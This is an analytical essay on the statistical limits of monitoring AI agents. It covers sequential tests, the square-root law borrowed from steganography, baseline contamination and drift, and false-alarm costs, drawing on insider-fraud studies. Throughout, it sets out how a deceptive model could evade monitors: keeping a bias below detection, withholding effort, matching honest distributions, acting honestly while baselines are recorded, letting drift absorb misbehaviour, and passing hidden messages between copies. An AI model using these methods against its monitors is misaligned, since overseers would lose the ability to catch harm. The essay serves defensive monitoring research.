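All of these limits work best for harm that trusted people almost never do. If a harm requires an unusual step, a monitor can watch for that step, and a bound such as the quantilizer's keeps the harm rare. If the same harm can come from ordinary actions, both kinds of protection weaken. With invented rates for trusted work, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would have these limits:

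| Harm | Rate in trusted work | Highest rate with q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a company's data | 1 in 1,000,000 tasks | 1 in 10,000 |
| Approving a payment to the wrong person | 1 in 2,000 payments | 1 in 20 |
| Recommending the worse of two suppliers | 1 in 5 recommendations | No limit |
| Giving up on a problem that more effort would have solved | 1 in 3 hard problems | No limit |

Deleting a company's data usually takes a command that few tasks call for, so a monitor has a good chance of flagging it. Detection is harder in work where deletion is routine, such as clearing out old records, because the harmful step may be an ordinary deletion applied to the wrong records.

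Approving a payment to a fraudster is the same routine action as approving one to a supplier, and the harm lies in who gets the money. Whether the fraudulent payment stands out depends on what the company records about the payee and how well the monitor can connect that record with the reason for the payment. A new payee might be rare enough to attract attention, but honest businesses also take on new suppliers.

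The online discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* raises a similar concern about training. One participant suggests that a KL penalty mainly keeps individual sentences natural and does little to control a model's long-term plans. The discussion also suggests that developers want to limit changes in the distribution of outcomes, not just of actions. In the payment example, ten fraudsters get paid even though the model's actions match the clerk's perfectly.

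A model may be able to slant its advice without taking any step that an honest adviser would avoid. When two suppliers are both reasonable choices, honest advisers can disagree about them or pick the worse one by mistake. A model that always favoured one supplier might reveal a pattern over many recommendations, but a single recommendation could look normal and still do serious harm if a company relied on it for a large decision.

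Withheld effort can be even harder to identify because the harm comes from something the model doesn't do. Honest workers sometimes miss a good idea or stop too early, so an ordinary failed attempt doesn't show whether the model could have succeeded. If the model fully matched a trusted policy, it would solve each problem as often as the trusted workers do, which would rule out extra failures. To check this, developers would need to know how often those workers would have solved the same problems, and they may not know that for work nobody has done before.

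Companies can sometimes change the work so that causing harm requires an unusual step. If every payment to a new account needs a second person's approval, a model diverting money to such an account must mislead that person or get around the rule, and honest clerks rarely do either. A similar rule is harder to find for slanted advice or withheld effort, because the harmful choice and the honest one may consist of the same ordinary steps.

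## Small deviations over long sequences

A single slanted recommendation can pass for an honest mistake, but thousands slanted in the same direction are hard to explain as mistakes, because honest mistakes go in both directions. A monitor that evaluates the whole sequence can therefore catch a deliberate bias that passes at every step.

Suppose an AI agent recommends one of two suppliers, A or B, for each purchase. Both are reasonable choices, and honest advisers recommend each half the time. A deceptive model recommends A 50.7% of the time. Either recommendation has a surprise of 1 bit, so neither a monitor that scores single steps nor the typicality test would flag the model. But a monitor that counts recommendations for A will detect the count drifting away from half the total.

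### How weak evidence adds up

The KL divergence between the slanted advice and the honest advice is about 0.0001 nats per recommendation. If the recommendations are independent, their divergences add up, so 10,000 of them carry 1 nat of evidence on average. Pinsker's inequality turns the total into an upper limit on total variation distance, which in turn limits how well any monitor can do:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL/2)

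The limit is about 0.07 after 100 recommendations and 0.71 after 10,000. After 20,000 it reaches 1 and no longer rules anything out. Because it is only an upper limit, it shows when detection is impossible but never guarantees that detection will succeed. In this example it is easy to work out the actual distance too:

| Recommendations | Upper limit on the distance | Actual distance | Chance of catching the slant with 1% false alarms |
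|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 18% |
| 100,000 | None | 0.97 | 98% |

The last column assumes the best possible test, run by someone who already suspects a slant towards A. After 100 recommendations, even that test is barely better than flagging agents at random. After 100,000, it almost always succeeds, although the model's behavior hasn't changed.

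### Tests that run while the agent works

The table assumes a finished record, but in practice a company would want to stop a slanted agent as soon as the evidence allows. Statisticians have developed sequential tests for this. In the 1940s Abraham Wald proposed keeping a running total of log-likelihood ratios. Each observation x adds log[q(x)/p(x)], where q(x) is its probability under the suspected behaviour and p(x) is its probability under normal behaviour. The test ends with an alarm if the total reaches an upper threshold, and it ends by clearing the agent if the total reaches a lower one.

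In the supplier example, a recommendation of A adds 0.0140 to the total and a recommendation of B subtracts 0.0142. On average, the total falls by 0.0001 per recommendation if the advice is honest and rises by 0.0001 if it is slanted. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that the KL divergence always determines these rates. For a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 5%, the thresholds are about 4.55 and −2.99. The test takes about 42,000 recommendations on average to catch a slanted agent and 29,000 to clear an honest one. A fixed-length test with the same error rates would need about 79,000.

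Wald's test assumes that the agent is either slanted from the start or honest throughout. If the agent gives 100,000 honest recommendations first, the total (in a version without the lower threshold) will have fallen by about 10, and the slanted advice will need another 100,000 recommendations just to bring it back to zero. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, solves this problem by never letting the total fall below zero:

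Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + log[q(xₙ)/p(xₙ)])

CUSUM raises an alarm when S crosses a threshold. *Distributionally Robust Quickest Change Detection using Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2023) credits Gary Lorden with showing in 1971 that CUSUM is optimal in the limit of very rare false alarms, and George Moustakides with proving in 1986 that it is exactly optimal. Optimal means that no other rule with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case average detection delay. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) states this more formally.

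When false alarms are very rare, the detection delay is about log γ divided by the KL divergence per step, where γ is the average number of steps between false alarms (*Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models*, 2023). A company can therefore make false alarms much rarer with only a modest increase in delay. But the KL divergence of a small slant is proportional to the square of the slant's size, so a slant half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

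At a rate of one false alarm per million recommendations, the formula overstates the delay for a signal this weak. A closer approximation gives about 37,000 recommendations, by which point the agent has recommended A about 260 more times than an honest adviser would have. Halving the slant would raise the delay to about 97,000 recommendations and the excess to about 340, so the smaller bias would do the company more damage before the alarm.

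### Not knowing what to look for

Both tests require q, the distribution of the misbehaviour, which a typicality-based monitor doesn't have. *E-valuator* (2025) applies a sequential test to AI agents by learning both distributions from examples. According to *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), a verifier scores the agent's progress after every step, and the test divides the probability of the scores so far in failed runs by their probability in successful runs. It raises an alarm if this ratio exceeds 1/α. With exact probabilities, the chance that a successful run ever triggers an alarm is at most α, however long the run lasts. When the ratio is estimated from a sample, this guarantee holds only with high probability. The method also needs labelled failures, which are hardest to get for a kind of harm that nobody has seen.

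A monitor can instead run many tests at once and average their evidence. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) uses this method to detect theft of a model's weights, the numbers that define it. The monitor recomputes which tokens a server should have returned, given a random seed fixed in advance, and records mismatches. Harmless mismatches are most plausible when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, so the monitor runs a separate test for each of several sizes of gap between candidates. In each test, the evidence starts at 1, rises after a response with a suspicious mismatch, and falls by at most half after a response without one. A steady excess of mismatches builds up evidence over many responses, even if no single response would justify an alarm.

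Averaging the results of many tests makes detection slower. If a company ran 1,000 tests on its purchasing agent and only one of them looked for a slant towards A, that test would need 1,000 times as much evidence as it would on its own to raise the average by the same amount. This is an extra 6.9 nats, or about 69,000 more recommendations. The extra number of recommendations grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests, so the company can run many tests if the agent does enough work. But at least one of the tests must respond to the harm.

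Real agents also violate the assumption that steps are independent. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that researchers should represent a model's behaviour as a series of dependent interactions and monitor deployed systems with sequential alarms. The running total still works if p and q are the probabilities of each action given everything that came before. But those probabilities are much harder to estimate for a coding agent than for honest advisers who split evenly between two suppliers.

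### The warden and the hidden message

Much of the theory of small deviations comes from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary-looking material such as photographs. Its standard example is the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons introduced in the 1980s. Alice and Bob are planning an escape from jail and can communicate only through a warden, who will separate them at the first sign of a hidden message. The warden's task resembles monitoring a deceptive model, since both involve using knowledge of normal traffic to decide whether the observed traffic is normal.

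Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's decision as a hypothesis test. Let P_C be the distribution of innocent messages, called covertexts, and P_S the distribution of messages with something hidden in them. A system is ε-secure if

KL(P_C‖P_S) ≤ ε

and perfectly secure if the divergence is zero. If the warden never accuses an innocent prisoner, the miss rate is at least 2^(−ε), with ε in bits. For ε = 0.1, the warden must miss at least 93% of hidden messages.

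When the prisoners send many independent messages, Cachin's definition divides the total divergence by the number of messages. A system can then count as 0.1-secure even though the total evidence against it reaches 10 bits after 100 messages. The guaranteed miss rate falls from 93% after one message to 0.1% after 100. A claim that an agent's behaviour is within some small divergence of the baseline therefore means little unless it is clear whether the limit applies to each step or to the whole record.

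Cachin also warned that the definition is only as good as the model of innocent messages. Suppose the prisoners encrypt their messages to look like random bits. The system would be perfectly secure if innocent prisoners also sent random bits, but no real warden would let prisoners exchange random bits.

### The square-root law

If the total evidence has to stay below a fixed limit, a longer record allows more deviation in total but less per step. In the supplier example, m extra recommendations of A spread over n recommendations have a total KL divergence of about 2m²/n. This stays constant if m grows in proportion to √n. To keep the distance at or below 0.07, the slant must shrink as the record grows:

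| Recommendations | Extra recommendations of A with a constant slant of 0.7 points | Extra recommendations of A with the distance at most 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 71 | 7 |
| 1,000,000 | 7,071 | 71 |

A bias is hard to detect only while it is small compared with the chance variation in an honest adviser's total, which grows with the square root of the number of recommendations. The standard deviation is 5 after 100 recommendations, 50 after 10,000 and 500 after a million, so 100 times as many recommendations allow ten times as much undetected bias.

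*Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) states the same law for steganography and dates its first suggestion to 2004 and its first proof to 2006. In the simplest version, an image consists of n independent pixels and the hidden message changes m of them. If m grows faster than √n, there is a detector whose error rate approaches zero as n grows. If m grows more slowly than √n, every detector eventually does little better than guessing. Later proofs cover images in which each pixel depends on the one before it, which is somewhat closer to the case of an agent, whose steps depend on earlier ones.

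Experiments also support the law. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008), Ker and three colleagues tested three real hiding methods and found that detector performance followed the predicted pattern. In *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (2019), Vlasov points out that hiding and detection had both changed a great deal since then, but nobody had repeated the practical tests.

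*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proved a similar law for radio. Alice sends Bob a faint signal through random noise while a warden, Willie, listens for any transmission. In n uses of the channel, she can send a number of bits proportional to √n while keeping the sum of Willie's two error rates close to 1. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, then for large n either Willie is almost certain to detect her or Bob can't read the message reliably. *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels* (Yu, Wei and Luo, 2020) shows that, as n grows, the total variation distance goes to 1 if the signal-to-noise ratio shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, and to 0 if it shrinks faster.

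In the proof by Bash and colleagues, Willie can detect Alice's transmission by measuring only the average power he receives, even though he knows nothing about the form of her signal. This works because every radio signal adds power. A company monitoring an AI agent has no similar quantity that rises with every kind of harm, so it has to choose what to count.

### When the law doesn't apply

The undetected total can grow only with the square root of the record's length when deviations leave some trace. If the hidden behaviour has exactly the same distribution as the normal behaviour, no evidence accumulates, and the undetected total can grow in proportion to the length itself.

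Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, show that for a broad class of channels, the hidden message can grow linearly with n if some mixture of the sender's possible signals gives the watcher exactly the same distribution as when the transmitter is off. Otherwise, it can grow only with √n. In one of their examples, the watcher receives a random stream of two equally likely symbols when the transmitter is off. A sender who uses both symbols equally often produces the same stream, so the message can be sent as fast as if nobody were watching.

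The payment clerk's log, which records only the decisions, has this property. A model that approves the fraudulent requests could match the clerk's counts every month for ten years, and no sequential test would detect it. Once the company also records which requests turned out to be fraudulent, the model's record no longer matches the clerk's, and evidence begins to accumulate.

Ker doubts that someone hiding messages in real images could know the images' distribution well enough to match it perfectly. A deceptive model may have an easier task, because most of its steps can be honest work.

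Uncertainty about the baseline also limits what a monitor can detect. Suppose the company estimated the honest rate of 50% from 10,000 past recommendations, with a standard error of half a percentage point. A slant of 0.7 points is then only 1.4 standard errors away, however long the company watches the new agent. The company would need about 79,000 baseline recommendations to reach the error rates used for Wald's test, even if it could watch the agent forever. If the slanted model produced the baseline itself, no amount of data would be enough. The problem is also worse if the honest rate varies between 49% and 51% as prices change, because a larger baseline doesn't remove that uncertainty.

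Researchers disagree somewhat about how much such uncertainty matters. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, by Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), excludes lasting uncertainty about the noise from its theorem and notes that this uncertainty may allow linear growth. Yet *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (2010), also by Ker, finds a parallel to the square-root law when the detector has imperfect knowledge of innocent messages. The results may be compatible if what matters is whether the detector's uncertainty shrinks as the record grows.

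Ahmadi and colleagues mainly study the opposite situation, in which the warden knows a great deal. Alice's faint signal travels alongside public transmissions. Willie uses everything obtainable about timing, protocols and equipment to subtract the public part, then tests what is left. The largest hidden message is about

(σ₀² / (σ_B² ln 2)) × √(Dn) bits

where D is the limit on total KL divergence, σ_B² is the variance of Bob's noise and σ₀² is the variance that remains on Willie's side after the subtraction. If better information halves σ₀², the hidden message is half as long. It still grows with √n, so side information changes the scale of the problem but not its rate of growth. When the remaining noise varies over time, the noisiest periods contribute most to the limit, and these are probably where extra information would help a monitor most.

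The purchasing company could get a similar benefit by recording prices and delivery times. Suppose these predict an honest adviser's choice 95% of the time instead of 50%. Over 10,000 recommendations, the number of slanted ones that fit within a distance of 0.07 then falls from about seven to about three. If the record predicted the honest choice with certainty, a single slanted recommendation would be enough to expose the model.

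### Which case an AI agent resembles

The limit on how much harm an agent can do undetected may differ for each kind of harm. Harm can grow with every step the agent takes if the log leaves out whatever distinguishes it from honest work. The square-root law is a reasonable guide when the log includes that information and the company knows the honest rate, which must also be stable. High-volume routine work, such as approving payments or sorting customer complaints, comes closest to meeting these conditions, if the company later finds out which decisions were right.

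Coding and research agents look more like the case in which the watcher is unsure how an honest agent would behave. Their tasks change from week to week, developers update the models, and nobody knows exactly how often an honest agent would abandon a hard problem or choose the weaker of two designs. Observing more steps then provides more data about the agent but doesn't establish what to compare it with. Developers could reduce the uncertainty by giving the same tasks to trusted workers or a different model, although that costs money and the other model may have its own biases.

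The law also depends on how many steps are altered, regardless of how much harm they cause. Sequential tests on long records therefore protect best against individually minor harms, such as a bias that must affect thousands of small purchases to matter. If the model can achieve its aim by slanting one recommendation on a large contract, little evidence accumulates. One slanted recommendation among 10,000 of these evenly split ones produces a distance below 0.01, and the distance shrinks as the number of honest recommendations grows.

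A model that only biases its own advice has an easier task than Alice in one respect. Alice has to send something that Bob can decode, and in most versions of the theory they need a shared secret to do it. The model needs neither a receiver nor a secret. Copies of a model that tried to pass hidden messages to one another would face the same requirements as Alice.

### Many copies of one model

A company may run a thousand copies of the purchasing agent at once, each giving 100 recommendations. If each copy has a slant of 0.7 points, the best test on any one copy would catch the slant only 1.4% of the time. Pooling the records would give the company 100,000 recommendations, enough to catch the slant 98% of the time.

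Pooling evidence works better for AI models than for people. A thousand human advisers have different habits and loyalties, so bias in one is weak evidence of bias in the others. Copies of a model have the same weights, so they are likely to share any hidden aim. By the square-root law, a thousand copies monitored together could do only about 32 times as much undetected harm as one copy monitored alone, so each could do only about 1/32 as much. An alarm would also be evidence against every copy.

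This advantage depends on the copies behaving alike. Suppose one copy in the thousand always recommends A, perhaps because of something in its instructions, and the rest are honest. Its 100 recommendations of A in a row would be unmistakable if the company examined that copy alone, but they raise the pooled total by only 50 above what is expected, which is well within the standard deviation of 158. A company would therefore have to test individual copies as well as the pool, and probably also groups of copies that share a task or a customer.

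The same issue arises in Ker's work on hiding a message across many images. Under mild conditions, the total amount that can be hidden without reliable detection still follows the square-root law. But the sender chooses how to spread the message and the detector chooses how to combine the evidence, and neither has a single best strategy. In 2010, Ker listed finding good ways to combine the evidence as an unsolved practical problem.

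Blind spots in the detector can weaken pooling further. Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025), in *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, report that the amount of data a sender can hide undetected in n real images can grow much faster than the square root of n, roughly as n^0.85. This happens because detectors hardly respond to changes in some images. At that rate, a sender with 100 times as many images can hide about 50 times as much data. The growth was generally slower when the sender planned with a different detector from the warden's, which supports keeping a monitor's details private.

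Pooled records also make harmless differences easy to find. With 100,000 recommendations, a test that catches a deliberate slant of 0.7 points 98% of the time will just as often flag a harmless preference of the same size, such as one caused by the order in which a form lists the suppliers. A strong statistical signal therefore shows that the company's agents differ from the baseline, but people still have to find out why.

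### Slow fraud by trusted people

Human employees have long been able to do harm through ordinary-looking steps. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012), produced for the CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University, examined 80 fraud cases in or related to the US financial sector, 67 by insiders and 13 by outsiders. The cases came from Secret Service files and had occurred since 2005. In the 47 insider cases with enough information for a timeline, the employee had worked for the organisation for more than five years on average before the fraud began. The fraud then went undetected for almost 32 months on average.

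Most of these frauds needed no unusual technique. In 71% of all 80 cases, the offender used access that the organisation had granted at some point or got around a procedure by non-technical means. One accountant added a fake employee to a client company's payroll and collected the wages for six years. She took more than $100,000 before her supervisor, who owned the client company, noticed missing cash while preparing to buy a house.

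The study's first finding is that criminals who worked "low and slow" did more damage and escaped detection for longer. Frauds that lasted at least 32 months cost an average of $479,000, compared with about $383,000 for shorter ones, but Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that the data show no definitive correlation between duration and damage. The longer frauds took much less per month, which the researchers suggest may have drawn less attention. This fits the supplier example, where the smaller slant did somewhat more damage over a much longer time, but the study has too few cases to test the theory.

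Nearly all the cases behind these averages ended in a conviction, so the study leaves out frauds that nobody discovered, which may have lasted longer, and those that organisations handled quietly. The cases also don't show how well a sequential test would have worked. Audits uncovered 41% of the frauds, and software is known to have helped detect only 6%. An AI agent may take more recorded steps in a day than a payroll clerk takes in a year, so a company that counts the right things could gather as much evidence in far less than 32 months.

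## Where the baseline comes from and what false alarms cost

Counting an agent's recommendations reveals a slant only if the company knows what the count should be. The company can take that baseline from the agent's own past, from people who do similar work, or from a weaker model it believes is safe, and an alarm means something different in each case.

### Three possible baselines

The easiest baseline to get is the agent's own record, which Amazon's cloud division, AWS, advises customers to use. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of metrics for each agent, such as how often it uses each tool, how often it passes a task to a person and how many tasks it completes. A companion page, *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, suggests tracking commits and commands for a coding agent. It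 also recommends automatically revoking an agent's credentials if the agent's behaviour departs far enough from the baseline.

A departure from this baseline shows that something has changed. The cause might be a new assignment, a software update, a fault, an intruder who has taken over the agent, or a model that has begun to act on a hidden aim. AWS is mostly concerned with ordinary faults, such as a gradual rise in false statements, and the method works well for these.

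A baseline taken from people can reveal that an agent has always behaved differently from trusted workers. But many differences will be harmless. For example, an agent may open hundreds of files in a minute or work through the night. It is also unclear which people to compare the agent with. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Google has used since 2018 to detect employees who misuse their access. The system compares what employees open with what their colleagues open, and identifies those colleagues from meetings, code reviews and reporting lines. AI agents have no colleagues in this sense, and the researchers call the choice of a substitute an open question.

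A developer could instead give the same tasks to a weaker model, perhaps one too limited to carry out a hidden plan. An alarm would then mean that the stronger model did something the weaker one probably wouldn't have done. That might be sabotage, or it might be the kind of better solution the developer wanted from the stronger model. These alarms would tend to come from the hardest tasks, where reviewers are least able to tell sabotage from a better solution. The comparison would also miss any bad habit that similar training gave both models.

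The choice of baseline also affects which cases reach the top of the reviewers' list. Senator, Goldberg and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, worked with records of about 5,500 employees at an undisclosed company. A separate team had added simulated attacks to the data, which in one month affected 98 user-days (a user-day is one person's activity on one day). The researchers ran the same detector with different baselines:

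| Baseline | AUROC | Malicious user-days in the top 500 | In the top 1,000 | In the top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same person's other days | 0.970 | 3 | 11 | 72 |
| All employees on the same day | 0.863 | 20 | 26 | 57 |

Comparing people with their own past gave the higher AUROC and found more attacks among the top 5,000 user-days. But a team that could review only 500 user-days would have found nearly seven times as many attacks by comparing people with everyone else. The data covered one month and two kinds of attack, so the two baselines might compare differently elsewhere. Still, the results suggest using more than one baseline.

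### When the model was already deceptive

AWS tells customers to record the baseline "during normal operation". If the model is already deceptive at that time, its deceptive behaviour will count as normal. Suppose a coding agent weakens one in every 200 tests that it edits, starting on its first day. After four weeks, the baseline will include this rate, and the monitor will raise no alarm while it continues. If the agent stopped, a monitor that detects departures in both directions might flag the honest behaviour as anomalous.

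Axelsson (2000) noted in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that an attacker could teach an anomaly detector to accept illegitimate activity. Kantchelian and colleagues measured how much contamination their system could tolerate by copying 980 events from simulated attacks into the training data as if they were normal. With up to four copies of each event, reviewers who checked the most suspicious 1 in 100,000 events would still have found some of the attack, but with 256 or more, the detector did worse than random selection.

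Those 256 copies come to about 250,000 events, or 0.0025% of the roughly ten billion in the training data. The test was a worst case, because the contamination matched the later attack exactly. Still, it shows that a baseline drawn almost entirely from honest behavior can fail to reveal one particular kind of harm.

Contamination is less of a worry when the baseline comes from a large workforce. Senator and colleagues treated all the real activity they collected as legitimate because malicious insiders were rare in the organisation. The same assumption is much riskier for an AI model because, if copies of one deceptive model produced the whole record, the share of contaminated behaviour depends on how often that model deliberately misbehaved.

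A deceptive model might also behave honestly while the company records its baseline. The baseline would then be sound, and any later harm that needed an unusual step would stand out. But the model loses little by waiting if it can do the harm through ordinary steps.

A second baseline can expose some contamination. If trusted programmers weaken one test in 2,000 and the agent weakens one in 200, comparing the agent with the programmers reveals a difference that comparing it with its own history would not.

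### Drift

A baseline also goes out of date as an agent gets new tools and assignments, and a model update can change the agent's behaviour suddenly. AWS warns that a baseline fixed at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. It recommends weekly rolling windows for agents that developers are still changing and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. Monitoring people has a similar problem. *Rising From the Ashes*, a 2026 paper on AI agents in cybersecurity, notes that each user's normal behaviour shifts over time, so analysts who understand the organisation have to keep adjusting the models.

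Each refresh of the baseline can absorb slow, unwanted change along with legitimate change. Suppose an agent skips a safety check in 1% of its tasks, and this share grows by 5% a week, to 1.05% after the first week. The monitor compares each week with the average of the previous four and raises an alarm if the share is more than 20% higher. Ignoring chance variation, each week is only about 13% above that average, so the alarm never goes off. After a year, the agent is skipping the check in 12.6% of its tasks. A baseline fixed in the first week would have triggered an alarm after four weeks.

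The increase need not be deliberate, since an agent might gradually pick up a bad shortcut. A company could guard against both by also comparing new behaviour with old baselines. But harmless changes would accumulate in that comparison too, and people would have to explain them. AWS's suggestion to match anomalies with software changes should help more with sudden shifts than with slow ones.

A model update creates a larger gap because the old record describes a different model. The company has to either accept a burst of alarms or record a new baseline. During the recording, the monitor has little to compare with, and if the updated model is deceptive, the new baseline may be contaminated from the start.

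Some features need less frequent refreshing. Kantchelian and colleagues trained versions of their detector on data ending as much as a year before the simulated attacks, and the oldest version found the most suspicious events about as well as the newest. The oldest version's learned rules were a year old, but Google still gave it current facts about each employee's role and colleagues. The relation between people's jobs and the files they open may change more slowly than the jobs or the files. Nobody has established an equally stable relation for AI agents.

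### Nine real alarms in ten thousand

Even a sound, current baseline can produce more alarms than anyone can investigate. Suppose a company's agents take ten million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. Suppose also that its monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day the monitor will raise about 10,000 false alarms and nine real ones, so about one alarm in 1,100 is real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the company needs more than 200 full-time reviewers.

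Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. If b is the share of actions that are harmful, d the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags, and f the false-alarm rate, then

P(harmful | alarm) = bd / [bd + (1 − b)f]

People who judge an alarm by the monitor's accuracy alone, forgetting how small b is, commit the base-rate fallacy. The false-alarm rate matters far more here than the detection rate. Raising detection from 90% to 100% would add one real alarm a day, while a lower false-alarm rate would change the reviewers' work completely:

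| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Real alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 9 | 47% |

Axelsson made this argument for a small computer installation that logs a million records a day and has two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. The anomaly detectors in the studies he reviewed had false-alarm rates several orders of magnitude above the level he thought was needed.

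He also expected operators to stop trusting a system long before they ran out of time to check its alarms. Research on power stations, mills and ships suggested that most operators would have lost trust by the time half the alarms were false. Nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security, so one half is a rough guide.

All of this assumes that the monitor flags harmful actions much more often than harmless ones. In the first example, it flags 90% of harmful actions and 0.1% of harmless ones, so an alarm multiplies the odds of harm by 900. The odds are still low after an alarm because they started at about one in a million, but reviewers have far fewer actions to check.

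Suppose a deceptive model chooses harmful actions that the monitor flags at the same rate as harmless ones. At the same threshold, the monitor catches 0.1% of the ten harmful actions each day, or about one every 100 days. In that time it raises a million false alarms. Because the rates are equal, an alarm doesn't change the odds that an action is harmful. If the harmful actions were more typical than the harmless ones, an alarm would be slight evidence that an action was harmless.

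### Why research results didn't carry over

Anomaly detection was popular in security research for decades but much less common in working networks. In their 2010 paper *Outside the Closed World*, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that this was mainly because machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding meaningful new ones. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector usually has examples only of normal behaviour. It must assume that these cover normal behaviour well enough for anything else to be suspicious.

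That assumption is hard to satisfy with live traffic. Even within one network, the mix of applications and the amount of data can vary greatly from hour to hour, so new but harmless activity is common. Mistakes also do more harm than in many other uses of machine learning. A shop loses little by recommending the wrong book, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage.

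Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between what a detector reports and what an operator needs to know. A detector may show that a connection is unusual without showing whether it breaks a rule or what the operator should do about it. They still thought anomaly detection could be useful, but advised researchers to target a narrow, well-understood threat and to find out why a detector works as well as how often.

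They saw the shortage of realistic test data as a serious obstacle, and later work supports this view. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined popular collections of measurements recorded over time. In Yahoo's collection, a single line of code, with settings chosen separately for each series, could find the anomalies in 316 of 367 series. In some other test sets, one anomalous stretch made up more than half of the data. A detector can score well on such tests without having to deal with the base-rate problem.

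Kantchelian and colleagues make a similar complaint about research on insider threats. Much of it uses a dataset in which a random process generated the normal activity, and the studies often report false-alarm rates of about 1%. Kantchelian and colleagues expect higher rates in a real company, where normal work is more varied, and even 1% would be far too high for Google.

### Two trials with real employees

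Google's system tries to avoid flagging actions merely because they are rare. It compares the probability of an action a for someone in a particular context c, such as a job and a set of colleagues, with the probability of that action across the company:

lift = P(a | c) / P(a)

Suppose a document accounts for one in ten million of the company's file accesses but one in a thousand of those by its project team. An access by a team member has a lift of 10,000, so it looks normal despite its rarity. If people in an unrelated department open the document a tenth as often as the company average, their accesses have a lift of 0.1 and look suspicious. The system learns these differences without examples of attacks by training on real pairs of people and actions and on artificial pairs that combine one person's context with another person's action.

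In the trial, fifteen employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work, such as plans for an unreleased device. To detect activity related to three of the four targets, reviewers would have had to check 1 in 10,000 events, which at Google means thousands a day. Kantchelian and colleagues judged this too many to review, so they combined each person's events over seven days and ranked the people. With ten people to investigate each day, the system found three or four of the fifteen employees.

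That is an impressive result in a company with more than 100,000 employees, but most of the attackers escaped. The researchers assumed that analysts would recognise an attacker whenever they investigated one, so the real number caught might be lower. The attackers were also looking outside their own areas, which the system is designed to detect. Kantchelian and colleagues say that it can't detect malicious actions that look like everyday ones, such as an employee stealing files relevant to their own job. Google relies on other defences for those.

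The second trial, reported in *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (Goldberg, Young and colleagues, 2017), continued the work of Senator and colleagues over a longer period. It covered 16 months of activity by 5,500 users, with 54 simulated attacks based on 28 scenarios. Which detector performed best varied widely from month to month, so nobody could have known in advance which to rely on. An automatic combination of detectors performed almost as well as the best one, with monthly AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.93.

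These figures can make a detector look better or worse than it is in practice. In the earlier study, only 72 of the top 5,000 user-days were malicious. But an analyst may need only a few good leads. In one later month, there were two groups of three insiders, with the members of each group working together. Out of about 150,000 user-days, the best detector ranked a day from one group 17th and a day from the other 13th. An analyst who investigated those days might have uncovered the rest of each plot.

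Neither study of the 5,500 employees could measure the true false-alarm rate, because nobody had checked all the other high-ranking user-days, and some may have contained real misconduct. An AI company would have the same problem with its agents' logs, and could not assume that undiscovered misconduct was rare.

### Language models as the first reviewers

The largest change since Sommer and Paxson wrote is that a language model can now read every alarm. In triage, the model closes the alarms it considers harmless and passes the rest to people. Security centres need this because they often receive tens of thousands of alarms a day. *CORTEX* (2025), which describes a triage system of several cooperating agents, cites studies in which nearly 99% of alarms were false.

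A language model can narrow the semantic gap by looking up who took an action and what their task was, then judging whether the action made sense. In early tests reported in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised all 50 real attacks in a set of 100 alerts and dismissed 46 of the 50 false alarms. On a second set, GPT-5 dismissed all 30 false alarms but missed one of the five real attacks.

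However, half of the first set was real, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models would perform at a realistic base rate. If a model passed 8% of the 10,000 daily false alarms on to people, matching Claude's four errors in 50, they would still get 800 false alarms a day and at most nine real ones. The second set is too small to rule out a similar error rate. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), which tests agents on live searches for evidence, describes their reliability at this work as largely unexplored.

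*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested triage by a language model in a simulated corporate network. The model closed 90% of the false alarms it saw, but it also discarded 31% to 44% of the attacks. As a rough guide, the same rates would cut the false alarms that the company's reviewers must check from 10,000 to 1,000, and the real ones from nine to five or six. The company would then catch only 50% to 62% of the harmful actions, down from 90%.

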